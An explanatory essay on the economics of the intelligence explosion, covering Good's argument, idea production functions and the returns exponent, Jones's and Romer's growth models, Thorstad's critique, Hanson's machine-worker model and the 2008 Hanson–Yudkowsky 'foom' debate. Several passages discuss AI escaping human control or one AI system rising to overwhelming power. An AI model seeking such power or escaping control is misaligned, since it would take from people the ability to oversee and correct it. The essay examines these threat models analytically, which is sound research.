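# Why academic economists long dismissed the intelligence explosion, and what changed

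## What an intelligence explosion means in economic terms

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help build more capable AI systems, which help build still more capable ones, at an accelerating pace. The British statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. It bears on what determines how fast living standards rise over decades and centuries, a question economists regard as their own. Yet from about 2000 to 2015 most academic economists ignored the idea or rejected it in passing. In 2026 Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, still described economists as slow to take the possibility seriously. They also argued that it had become a question of measurable parameters.

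### Good's argument

Good made the argument in a few lines of an essay called *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Set out as premises and conclusions, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
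4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

The third line follows from the first two, but the fourth does not follow from the third, and most of the economic dispute is about what else the fourth requires. If a machine can design a better machine, that guarantees one more improvement, perhaps a long series of them. An explosion also requires that the improvements not shrink too fast.

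In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) made the missing assumption explicit. He called it the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He also gave an example of how it could fail, in which a 10 percent gain in intelligence yields only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine is better than its designer, but even an endless series of them never gets more than about 21 percent beyond the starting point. The thesis would also fail if intelligence has a ceiling, or if more intelligent systems are not much better at design.

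Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many later quotations, including Chalmers's, leave out that condition. So even in the original essay, whether the explosion would happen was a separate question from whether people would survive it and stay in charge.

### Four claims that are often run together

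Debates about AI and growth tend to slide between four claims:

- AI systems contribute to the development of more capable AI systems, which then contribute more (recursive self-improvement).
- This process is strong enough that AI capabilities grow ever faster (an intelligence explosion; in the strict mathematical sense, capabilities reach infinity in finite time).
- The economy grows about ten times faster than it does today, often put at 20 or 30 percent a year (explosive growth).
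- Humanity dies out or loses control of its future to AI systems.

A person can accept that AI is improving AI and still deny that an explosion will follow, because the feedback may be too weak for progress to sustain its own acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reaches roughly this conclusion. It measures AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results on many tests, and calculates that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised AI research productivity by at least 15 percent. It estimates that the actual figure is about 9 percent, based on 16 points of progress on the index and a survey in which engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using its models. This estimate is rough and relies on one company's self-reports.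 Cunningham and his colleagues thought the fourfold figure was too high, which would make the true return lower, but they also expected the return to be rising.

An intelligence explosion need not bring explosive growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones divided all work into cognitive and physical tasks and considered what happens if a machine's cognitive ability becomes infinite. If the economy cannot do without physical tasks, unlimited intelligence may have only modest direct effects on output, because goods still have to be made and moved. But the superintelligence might invent far more productive ways to do physical work, in which case output would explode too. Cunningham's team add that growth might also fail to explode if AI accelerates only at a narrow set of skills, such as optimising algorithms whose results a computer can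 check, while the broader abilities that most firms would pay for improve at an ordinary pace.

Explosive economic growth does not require machines that improve themselves, either. Aghion and colleagues also describe an economy in which machines take over every task in producing goods while technology improves at a steady, ordinary rate. The economy's growth rate rises without limit even though no machine redesigns itself.

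A growth rate does not measure who is in control, and Chalmers listed both the end of poverty and the end of the human race as possible results of an intelligence explosion. Disaster could also happen without rapid growth. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argued that the slow, hard-to-automate tasks that hold back the economic gains from AI may speed up the risks, since breaking one link in a chain can do great damage. An AI that is superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. An economist who shows that growth will stay moderate has therefore not answered the AI risk writers, mostly outside economics departments, who argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

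### Production, productivity and substitution

Economists describe a firm or a whole economy with a production function, a rule that gives the output for each combination of inputs, usually labour and capital (machines, buildings and the like). For a laundry with ten washing machines and ten workers, the production function gives the weight of washing it can do in a day, and how much it could do with twenty machines and the same ten workers. Economists usually assume that doubling every input doubles output. Doubling the machines alone would increase output by less. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) gives the example of a second earth, which, with all its workers and capital, would presumably double world output.

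Total factor productivity is the part of output that measured labour and capital do not account for. If the laundry's machines and working hours both grow by 2 percent and its output grows by 3 percent, its total factor productivity has grown by 1 percent. The cause might be a better detergent or a better rota, and the measure does not distinguish between them. Economists use it as a gauge of technology because they lack a better one. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI researchers do something similar when they count any improvement in AI that is not explained by growth in computing power as "algorithmic progress".

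The capital share is the fraction of income that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers. If the laundry has £300,000 left after paying for soap and electricity, and pays £200,000 of it in wages, its capital share is one third. According to Trammell and Korinek, the capital share in developed countries has historically also been about one third.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose machines become 1 percent cheaper relative to workers. If laundries respond by using half a percent more machines per worker, the elasticity is 0.5; if they use 2 percent more, it is 2. The elasticity between left and right shoes is zero, because nobody would buy extra left shoes without right ones, even at a discount. The elasticity between factory-made and handmade goods is high.

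Much turns on whether the number is above or below one. Imagine an economy with a capital share of one third that suddenly acquires a hundred times as much capital, with the same workers and the same technology. If the elasticity is the same at every level of capital, the standard formulas give:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output, as a multiple of the old level | New capital share |
|---|---|---|
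| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 4.6 | 33% |
| 2 | 16 | 83% |

In the first row, labour is a bottleneck that limits total output. Even infinite capital would raise output by only half, and the machines' owners would earn almost nothing from them. In the last row, machines can replace workers, so output can keep rising as long as someone keeps building machines. Trammell and Korinek report that estimates for capital and labour have generally been well below one, which is the case Aghion and colleagues used for their account of bottlenecks. But those estimates describe past machines, and an AI system that could do everything a worker does would be a different kind of capital.

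### The one-equation model

Research has a production function too. An idea production function relates the rate of new discoveries to research effort and to what researchers already know. The simplest version that can produce an explosion drops everything except the feedback:

dA/dt = kA^φ

Here A is the level of technology or AI capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k is a constant. The exponent φ is the returns parameter, which determines whether existing capability makes the next advance easier or harder. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^(φ−1). When φ is below one, the growth rate falls as A rises. When φ equals one, the growth rate is constant and A rises exponentially. When φ is above one, the growth rate increases with A, and A reaches infinity in finite time. Aghion and colleagues write the exponent as 1 + φ, so their borderline is zero instead of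 one.

If A starts at 1 and initially grows at 3 percent a year, k is 0.03. Solving the equation then gives a growth rate after t years of 0.03 / (1 − 0.03(φ − 1)t).

| φ | Growth after 50 years | Growth after 100 years | Level of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 1.2% | 6.25 after 100 years |
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 20 after 100 years |
| 1.5 | 12% | – | infinite after about 67 years |

After ten years, the growth rate is 3.5 percent in the explosive case and 2.6 percent in the case that fizzles out, a difference that a couple of recessions could hide. The explosive case passes 30 percent in year 60 and 300 percent in year 66. The explosion can be much further away even when the exponent is above one. With φ at 1.1, the model takes 333 years to reach infinity. Davidson and colleagues write that in their own, larger model, too, the blow-up may take many decades near the threshold.

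The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubted that anyone working in the field takes the infinity literally. They expect the equation to stop fitting before the date when it reaches infinity, much as exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish until the food runs out. Their claim is that it may fit well over a large range of capability first. Ord also showed that growth can accelerate for ever without reaching infinity at any date. If dA/dt equals A multiplied by its own logarithm, for instance, A eventually exceeds every exponential but remains finite at all times. The power-law form of the equation excludes this case, so the three-way division is stark partly because of the choice of formula.

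Ord's exposition of the recent models explains how φ can be above one even though researchers in most fields find that new ideas get harder to come by. In a standard idea production function, discoveries depend on the number of researchers, L, raised to a power λ, and on existing technology raised to the power 1 − β, where β captures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, φ is 1 − β, which is below one. If the researchers are software and A measures how efficiently that software runs, doubling A doubles the number of researchers that the same computers can support, and φ becomes 1 + λ − β. With illustrative values of 0.6 for λ and 0.4 for β, automating research raises φ from 0.6 to 1.2. Ideas still get harder to find at the same rate, but the number of researchers now grows fast enough to more than make up for it. Ord notes that this is strictly an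 explosion of research labour, since A measures the software's efficiency and the machines have not become cleverer.

The value of φ also depends on how one measures A. Progress in computer chess looks steady on the usual rating scale, which is logarithmic, but exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent, so φ is 0 on the first scale and 1 on the second. A true blow-up appears on both scales, because when a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm. Other changes of scale can remove the blow-up. For example, a system's average time between mistakes can go to infinity while its accuracy only rises to 100 percent.

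Much of the later dispute between economists and believers in an explosion concerns the size of φ and whether it stays constant. There are good reasons to think it might not. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up some parts of research until those parts can't be improved further or the other parts limit overall progress. In the worked example, suppose φ is 1.5 for fifty years, then drops to 0.5, and k rises from 0.03 to 0.48 at the same time so that the growth rate doesn't jump. Growth climbs to 12 percent, then falls back to 3 percent by year 100. By then A is 256, nearly thirteen times its level under steady growth, so the spurt would have transformed the world without an explosion. For the first fifty years, however, A follows the same path as in the case that goes to infinity in year 67, so measuring growth during that time could not distinguish the two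 cases.

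## Why growth theory treated runaway growth as a flaw in a model

Before economists met the argument about self-improving machines, they already had firm views about what a good theory of growth should look like. In 1961 the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor listed six "stylised facts", broad regularities that he thought such a theory should explain. Jones and Romer (2010), in *The New Kaldor Facts*, give them as follows:

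- Output per worker grows at a sustained rate.
- Capital per worker also grows at a sustained rate.
- The return on capital is stable.
- The ratio of capital to output is stable.
- Labour and capital receive stable shares of national income.
- Growth rates vary appreciably among the fast-growing countries.

Together, the first five describe balanced growth, a path on which output grows at a constant rate and the shares of labour and capital stay constant. The model that Robert Solow and Trevor Swan published in 1956 reproduces all five. Each extra machine per worker adds less to output than the one before, so a country cannot keep growing merely by saving and building. Growth continues only because technology makes workers more productive. The modeller assumes the rate at which technology improves, so the model cannot be used to predict whether that rate will one day rise.

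Jones and Romer wrote that by 2010 these five facts had moved from research papers into textbooks, and that there was no longer any interesting debate about how to explain them. Economists expected a new model to produce balanced growth. If growth ran away instead, they took that as a sign of a flaw in the model.

The American record gave economists good reason to treat runaway growth as a flaw in a model. In *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, Charles Jones (1995) imagined an economist in 1929 who draws a straight line through the logarithm of US output per person since 1880 and extends it to 1987. The forecast is only about 5 percent too high. Electrification, mass education, computers and a large rise in trade had not permanently raised the growth rate.

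Still, a century of steady growth is weaker evidence against an explosion than it looks. Jones compared average growth before 1929 with average growth after 1950 and found a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −1.69 to +1.88 points. If the one-equation model starts at 1.8 percent growth in 1880 with φ at 1.1, average growth is only about a quarter of a point higher in the later period than in the earlier one. That difference is well inside the interval, yet the model goes to infinity around the year 2435. To rule out such a case, Jones also needed data on research.

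### Romer's accelerating growth and Jones's objection

Paul Romer had reopened the question of where technology comes from. In Romer (1986), in *Increasing Returns and Long-Run Growth*, firms invest in knowledge, some of which leaks to other firms, and each addition to knowledge can raise output by more than the last. Growth in output per person can then rise over time, even with a constant population. Romer thought that the long record supported this, and used Angus Maddison's estimates for whichever country had the highest productivity at the time:

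| Leading country | Period | Growth in output per hour worked, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 1700–1785 | −0.07 |
| United Kingdom | 1785–1820 | 0.5 |
| United Kingdom | 1820–1890 | 1.4 |
| United States | 1890–1979 | 2.3 |

So economists did not regard acceleration as absurd. Romer (1989), in *Increasing Returns and New Developments in the Theory of Growth*, even listed the tendency of growth rates to increase among the questions that growth theory could now address. (Jones's straight line starts in 1880, after much of the increase in the table had already happened.)

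But Romer limited the acceleration, partly for a mathematical reason. Economists often solve a growth model by looking for the path that gives people the greatest total well-being, with later years discounted. If consumption can grow fast enough, that total is infinite and there may be no best path, which is a problem for the model whether or not such growth could happen. Romer therefore assumed diminishing returns in research, so that doubling the inputs yields less than double the new knowledge. This limits how fast knowledge can grow and keeps the total finite.

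In 1990 Romer published a different model, in which people search deliberately for new designs. Jones reduced it, along with similar models by other economists, to one equation:

dA/dt = δ L_A A

Here L_A is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. This is the borderline case, φ = 1. Dividing both sides by A shows that technology grows at a rate of δ times the number of researchers. With a fixed number of researchers, that rate is constant. Doubling their number permanently doubles the growth rate, and if their number rises exponentially, so does the growth rate.

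Jones found that the United States had fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers in research and development in 1950 and almost a million by the late 1980s. Japan went from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987. Under Romer's equation, a fivefold increase in researchers should have raised growth from 2 percent a year to 10 percent. Instead, total factor productivity growth showed no clear trend in the United States or Germany and fell in France and Japan. Pooling the four countries because ideas cross borders does not reconcile the equation with the data, since research effort rose in all of them. Jones thought it too contrived to save the equation by supposing that some other force had been lowering productivity at just the right exponential rate.

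His remedy was to let φ fall below one. The growth rate then settles at

g = n / (1 − φ)

where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers, which in the long run cannot exceed population growth. With φ at 0.5 and 1 percent more researchers each year, technology grows at 2 percent. Jones noted that with φ equal to one and a growing population there is no steady path at all, because "growth is explosive". He counted this against setting φ at one. A companion paper, Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed a modified version of Romer's model that fits the evidence.

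The repaired model made economists more inclined to expect a slowdown than an explosion. According to Jones (2002), the share of American workers in research tripled between 1950 and 1993, to more than three quarters of a percent. That share cannot keep rising forever, and once it stops and the population levels off, growth in the model falls towards zero.

### How much harder ideas have become to find

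Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb extended the argument from national totals to particular technologies in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad reports their finding that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at the old pace only because the industry put eighteen times as much research effort into them.

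Trammell and Korinek cite the same study's estimate that φ is −2.1 for the economy as a whole. A negative value means existing knowledge makes the next discovery harder, presumably because people have already made the easy ones. If twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast, a φ of −2.1 implies that each time technology doubles, sustaining the same growth rate takes between eight and nine times as much research effort.

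Semiconductors look far better by this measure. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 makes about 21 doublings, or roughly a three-million-fold improvement. Effort rose eighteen-fold over that period, so each doubling made the next only about 14 percent harder on average.

The economy-wide estimate also depends on who counts as a researcher. Jones and Romer used productivity growth of about 1 percent a year and growth in researchers of about 4 percent, for the United States from 1960 to 1993, which in the formula above gives φ = −3. They added that official statistics may miss half of true growth, and that people without the title of researcher also have ideas. With generous allowances for both, φ is about 0.5, so the estimates vary widely but all stay below one.

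### Silence, rejection and low odds

An economist could "dismiss" the intelligence explosion by never mentioning it, by arguing against it, or by judging it improbable. The Yale economist William Nordhaus surveyed the literature just after this period, and his remarks help distinguish the three.

Silence was the most common response. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity*, found much writing about robots but "remarkably little writing on Singularity" in modern macroeconomics. He warned that his section on superintelligence was likely to read like science fiction to people trained in economics. None of the few automation papers he listed included a singularity, and one, by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, had a balanced growth path.

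Nordhaus wrote that empirical researchers had not taken unbounded growth rates seriously, and gave two reasons. Productivity growth had not accelerated in recent years, and the models that produced unbounded growth rates relied on what he called an unattractive assumption, that research does not have diminishing returns. He referred readers to Jones's 1995 papers for the details. These were good reasons, but they applied to economies in which people do the research. Nordhaus noted that the mechanism in those models differs from the one he went on to study, in which computers replace labour.

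Low probability estimates are harder to find in this period because few economists considered runaway growth at all. Nordhaus did, and he concluded from tests on American data that the singularity was not near. Jones and Romer came close to considering it in 2010 when they wrote that growth might even increase again this century, but they had in mind better institutions, more education and the entry of China and India into research.

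The word "dismissed" describes this period only loosely. Most economists said nothing about an intelligence explosion, and those who argued against runaway growth were writing about human researchers.

Ignorance of computers cannot be the whole explanation, because one leading economist was also a founder of artificial intelligence. In *The Shape of Automation* (1965), Herbert Simon wrote that within his own time "computers will be able to do anything a man can do". Yet he expected them to bring a "continuing, but not greatly accelerated, rise in productivity". Nordhaus thinks these two beliefs are inconsistent, and traces the problem to a step in Simon's reasoning about wages. Under competition, the price of a good equals what its maker pays for labour and capital. If automation reduces the amounts needed, wages or interest rates must rise until price and cost are equal again. Simon assumed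 that savers would supply capital freely at a roughly constant interest rate, so the gain had to go to wages. He also assumed that capital's share of income would stay nearly constant, which is Kaldor's fifth fact. But if machines can do any job, one would expect that share to change.

Langlois (2002) finds another idea in Simon's 1960 work, which he calls cognitive comparative advantage. People and computers think differently, so each will end up with the tasks that suit it best relative to the other. This explains how people could keep their jobs alongside very capable machines, but not why output would fail to accelerate when machines can be built in any number.

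In the 1960s, even Simon's modest forecast of steady growth seemed extravagant to some. *Automation Anxiety* (2013) describes a review in which the economist Robert Heilbroner calculated that Simon's assumed growth of 3 percent a year would raise average family income to $224,000, in 1966 dollars, after a century. Heilbroner found it hard to believe that people would keep wanting more for anywhere near that long.

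### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

Thorstad turned the economists' evidence directly against the intelligence explosion. He was willing to grant that machines might reach human-level intelligence. What he disputed was the speed and duration of the growth that would follow, which on the accounts he criticised continues until machines exceed people by about as much as people exceed mice. He gave five reasons for doubt:

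- The claim is extraordinary, so it starts with a low probability and needs strong evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find.
- One component that resists improvement can hold up the rest.
- Energy, money and the laws of physics set limits.
- Exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance.

Thorstad compared research to fishing in a pond where the fish that are easiest to catch go first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded over forty approved medicines in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. He expected the objection that machines will be better researchers than people, and replied that the easy discoveries run out no matter who does the research.

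His evidence is most damaging to an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) models a system's rate of improvement as the design effort applied to it divided by its resistance to improvement. Bostrom supposed that capacity had been doubling every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, which would mean that resistance falls as systems improve. If the system then supplies its own design effort, its intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9, and becomes infinite at 18. In fact, the design effort for chips had risen eighteen-fold, so resistance had been rising, and the history Bostrom relied on does not support his model.

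The argument from linear gains is less secure. Two of Thorstad's examples are chess and Go, where he measures progress in Elo ratings. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so exponential improvement looks linear on it. But Thorstad is right that anyone who claims exponential growth in intelligence should specify what is growing. Transistor counts rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

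He also warned against extending a curve because it has been steep so far. In a well-known 1960 model, world population followed a curve that reached infinity in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and demographers now expect a peak or a plateau.

### The longer record, and who does the research

That population curve is also the best evidence for the other side, since it had fitted a very long stretch of history. Jones and Romer, who had assumed different values of φ in their earlier models, included "accelerating growth" in their own list of facts in 2010. Between 25,000 BC and AD 1, world population grew by about 0.016 percent a year; in recent decades it has grown about a hundred times faster. The price of artificial light fell by 2.3 percent a year in the nineteenth century and 6.3 percent in the twentieth, after hardly changing for tens of thousands of years.

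They explain the acceleration with a loop between people and ideas. Suppose that each person has a fixed number of ideas a year, that land is fixed, and that population always expands until everyone lives at subsistence. Better ideas feed more people, so population is proportional to A^(1/β), where β is land's share of output. More people have more ideas, so

dA/dt = αA^(1/β)

where α is the number of ideas per person. Since β is below one, the exponent is above one, and both ideas and population reach infinity in finite time. If β is a half, the exponent is 2. The loop broke because there are limits to how many children people can have and, as they became richer, to how many they wanted. Ideas then raised incomes instead of producing more people to have ideas.

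On this account, Jones's finding that φ is below one describes the period after the loop broke. Jaime Sevilla of the research institute Epoch AI made a similar argument in reply to *Summary*, Harris's (2024) condensed version of Thorstad's paper for an online forum. Sevilla argued that even with strongly diminishing returns to research, standard growth models predict faster-than-exponential growth if AI can do most economically useful tasks and output can buy more AI workers. Income can be turned into computers, but it cannot quickly be turned into human researchers.

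Thorstad answered that his paper was about machine intelligence and that economists, who were quite sceptical in their own literature, could settle the economic question themselves. He also called it "deeply misleading" to say that growth had accelerated for most of history. In his view, the world had moved from slower to faster modes of growth, none of which was itself accelerating. Ryan Greenblatt, another participant, replied that this sounded very much like acceleration over a long period. The data for early centuries are too thin to settle whether the rise was smooth or came in jumps, as the economist Robin Hanson has argued. Either way, the growth rate has been constant only for the last century and a half of the past ten thousand years.

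Thorstad's reply about the pond is correct in that machines would face the same difficult problems. But in Jones's formula, the growth rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows as well as on how fast ideas run out. If φ is −2.1, the unfavourable estimate, and the number of researchers doubles every year, technology grows by about 22 percent a year. For chips, the loop that Ord described for software could even sustain itself, because doubling performance would double the number of machine researchers that a given budget can run and make the next doubling only 14 percent harder. Both calculations assume that machines do all the research and that nothing else slows them, such as the time needed to build a chip factory or run an experiment.

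## Early exchanges: Kurzweil, Hanson and Yudkowsky

While growth theorists tied technological progress to the number of human researchers, a few writers asked what would happen once machines did the research. The best known was Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who had worked on character and speech recognition. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) contains a short economic argument. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a review from the American think tank FAI, reconstructs it in three steps. First, incomes rise mainly because labour productivity rises. Second, productivity rises mainly because technology improves. Third, as in Good's argument, an AI that can do whatever people do can improve itself, so technology should improve ever faster and incomes should follow.

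### Kurzweil's forecast and Kling's response

The book gave no growth forecast of Kurzweil's own, but in a January 2001 essay he wrote that the American economy could safely grow faster than 3.5 percent a year and that long-run growth would be "double exponential", meaning that the growth rate itself rises exponentially. He thought recessions would probably be shallow and short. According to FAI, growth between 2002 and 2024 exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. The deepest recession since the 1930s occurred between those two years.

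In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil acknowledged that measured productivity growth had slowed. He argued that official statistics miss most of the value of digital goods because so many are free. He valued the time Americans spend on social media at the minimum wage and got more than $1 trillion a year, about 5 percent of American output in 2020. Even if all of this value had been added over fifteen years, counting it would raise annual growth by only about a third of a percentage point, too little to bring growth up to the forecast. FAI suggests a more natural explanation, that each tenfold improvement in computing benefits people less than the last.

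The economist Arnold Kling took the argument seriously when the book was new, and applied it to the national debt. He described four futures, depending on whether advanced AI arrived and whether the United States cut its promised pension and health benefits. If AI succeeded, he wrote, the debts that worried economists would look like "a molehill by 2040". He said the economy would have won its race against the cost of benefits if output per person in 2025 was more than five times its level when he wrote, which requires growth of about 8 percent a year for two decades. By FAI's figures, output per person rose from about $44,000 to about $70,000, a factor of 1.6.

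These failed predictions count against the belief that better computers must lead to faster growth. They are weaker evidence about machine researchers, because for almost all of the period no machine could do a researcher's job.

### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had trained in physics and spent nine years as a computer researcher, looked much further back than Kurzweil. In a 2000 paper and a 2008 article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, he described the past as a sequence of growth modes. Growth is roughly exponential within each mode until, with little warning, a new mode begins with a far shorter doubling time. A summary reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) lists perhaps four such beginnings: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about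 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago.

The world economy now doubles roughly every 16 years. Hanson calculated that if the next jump in the growth rate resembled the earlier ones, the new doubling time would be between a week and a month, and the transition would take a few years at most. An economy that doubles every month is 4,096 times as large after a year.

On this reading, the steady growth that Kaldor and Jones documented is what one would expect inside a mode, even in its last decades. But the evidence for any particular jump is thin. The projected speed comes from only two ratios, farming to foraging and industry to farming, and Hanson's projections varied considerably. The median of an earlier projection was a switch around 2025 to a doubling time of one to two years, but no such switch had happened by the end of that year. Hanson called the record a useful but weak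 guide, and gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before.

### A growth model with machine workers

The growth modes say nothing about what would cause the next jump. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), supplied a candidate by making one change to the standard Solow–Swan model. Output is

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

where A is technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. The change is that labour can be human or mechanical, so L = H + U, where H is human workers and U is machines clever enough to replace them. The price of computers halves every two years regardless of what happens elsewhere in the model.

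At first a machine that could do a person's job costs far more than the person, so nobody builds one. Ordinary computers do the few tasks where their advantage is greatest, which makes human work more valuable. Wages are proportional to output per person, so they rise as the economy grows. Eventually computer prices fall until a machine worker costs no more than a human one. Investors then build machine workers until the wage for either kind of labour is tied to the cost of a machine. After that, wages fall as fast as computer prices, possibly below what a person needs to live on. People could still grow rich if they owned a constant share of the capital.

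A second version of the model has a range of jobs, which machines take over one by one. A computer that takes over a job replaces the person who did it and complements the people in all the other jobs. The model can therefore fit two centuries in which machines mostly raised wages and still predict that wages will fall once few human jobs remain.

In the simple version, the steady growth rate before machine workers arrive is

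g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

where a is the growth rate of general technology, h that of the human population, and p the rate at which computer prices fall. Afterwards, labour's exponent α drops out of the population term and joins γ. Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, with technology growing at 1 percent a year and population at 1.5 percent.

| | Before machine workers | After |
|---|---|---|
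| Top of the fraction | 2.07% | 10.36% |
| Bottom of the fraction | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Growth rate | 4.3% a year | 45% a year |
| Doubling time | 16 years | 18 months |

The numerator becomes five times as large because all labour now gets cheaper along with computers. The denominator falls by half because the economy can spend its output on more workers, which it could not do when workers had to be born and raised. If computer prices halved only every four years, the same formula would still give about 25 percent.

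Reserving some jobs for humans slows this only mildly. If work that only people can do has an exponent of 0.05, the doubling time is 27 months instead of 18. This result depends on the form of the equation, which sets the elasticity of substitution at exactly one. With a much lower elasticity, the human-only jobs would be a bottleneck.

Hanson called these estimates conservative. In a more dramatic version of his model, technology improves with production experience instead of at a fixed rate. Lowering labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.24 and raising that of computers by the same amount then makes the growth rate rise continually instead of holding steady. Hanson set this version aside, much as Romer had restricted his own model to keep growth within bounds. This made practical sense, because a model that switches from ordinary to runaway growth when a parameter changes by 0.01 is of little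 use for forecasting.

In all of these versions, the economy grows fast because machine workers multiply, which Hanson called an "intelligence population explosion". No machine is smarter than a person or redesigns itself.

### The debate of 2008

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist at what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought this left out the most important part. He and Hanson argued about it in late 2008 on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias. They agreed that machine intelligence would probably appear within a century, that its impact would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should already be working on making it safe. They disagreed about "foom", the sudden rise of a single AI system from near powerlessness to overwhelming power. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and believed Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

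Yudkowsky's case, which he spread over many posts, comes down to five premises:

1. In the past, whatever did the designing hardly changed. Natural selection designed brains and brains designed tools, but the tools did not redesign the brains.
2. An AI that understands its own program can rewrite it, and so become better at rewriting it.
3. Once that loop closes, progress either stops quickly or becomes extremely fast.
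4. Returns to better mind design do not run out near the human level.
5. One project captures most of the gain before others can copy it.

Hanson granted that the second would be something new, but he doubted that one new factor would have such an effect. He argued that dozens of influences on growth had come and gone over the last few million years, many of them reinforcing one another, and that the usual result was still exponential growth. The growth rate had jumped and stayed up only three times. He preferred to rely on concepts from growth economics, which thousands of researchers had tested on real cases over decades.

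Yudkowsky replied that a trend is only as reliable as its cause. Moore's law, for example, depends on engineers who think at human speed, so it makes no sense to extend it past the point where machines do the engineering. In his simple model, the researchers run on the computers they design, and computer speed doubles every two years of the researchers' own time. If s is their speed relative to ours, then ds/dt = 0.35s², which is the one-equation model with φ = 2, and s goes to infinity in just under three years. Yudkowsky added that this would hold only as long as Moore's law would otherwise have continued. The model also leaves out the time that chip factories and experiments take.

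Hanson tried to test the first premise against history. If changes in what does the designing matter most, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, yet the three jumps look similar in size. Yudkowsky objected that population and output are poor measures of how well a process designs things, though he admitted it had never occurred to him that his view should yield quantitative predictions. He also had a fair complaint about Hanson's standard, since the assumption driving Hanson's growth model, that anyone can buy a worker for the price of a computer, had no more historical support than Yudkowsky's own. But critics can at least change one number in Hanson's model and see what follows.

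For the third premise, Yudkowsky gave examples of self-improvement loops that stop. A compiler, a program that translates code into a faster form, can be run on itself once for a gain of perhaps 50 percent, but running it again brings no further improvement. EURISKO, an early AI program that revised its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes and then stalled. He thought that anything between stopping and exploding would require an improbably exact law of diminishing returns. But in the one-equation model, improvement neither stops nor explodes for any φ between zero and one. Yudkowsky's better argument was about timescale. A processor running at 2 gigahertz performs about 10^15 steps in a week and 10^19 in a century, so it would be a coincidence if progress happened at a speed that people could follow, though less of one if slow physical work set the pace.

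The fourth premise led to the question that both came to regard as central, whether intelligence depends on a few deep insights or on many small ones. Yudkowsky pointed out that evolution did not need ten times as long for each further step towards the human brain, and that a brain only about three times the expected size for a primate had produced science. Hanson attributed human dominance mainly to language and culture, which let people accumulate what others had learned. He compared a mind to a city, whose efficiency comes from many details being right, and said nobody expects a theory that would suddenly make one city worth more than all the rest. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's power would multiply it by a million, but he reckoned that going from insignificance to world domination would take a factor of more than 10^20. Yudkowsky answered that this misdescribed his scenario,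 in which programmers might spend years bringing the AI to the critical point. After that, he thought, a factor of between a hundred and a million might be enough for it to develop molecular manufacturing.

Large language models have since provided some evidence for both Hanson's and Yudkowsky's views. Companies trained these models on vast amounts of text with ever more computing power, which fits Hanson's view that content and hardware matter more than a series of brilliant designs. But Hanson had also called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right architecture. He admired Cyc, a huge hand-built database of common-sense facts, which Yudkowsky rightly considered a dead end.

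### Fast growth without a takeover

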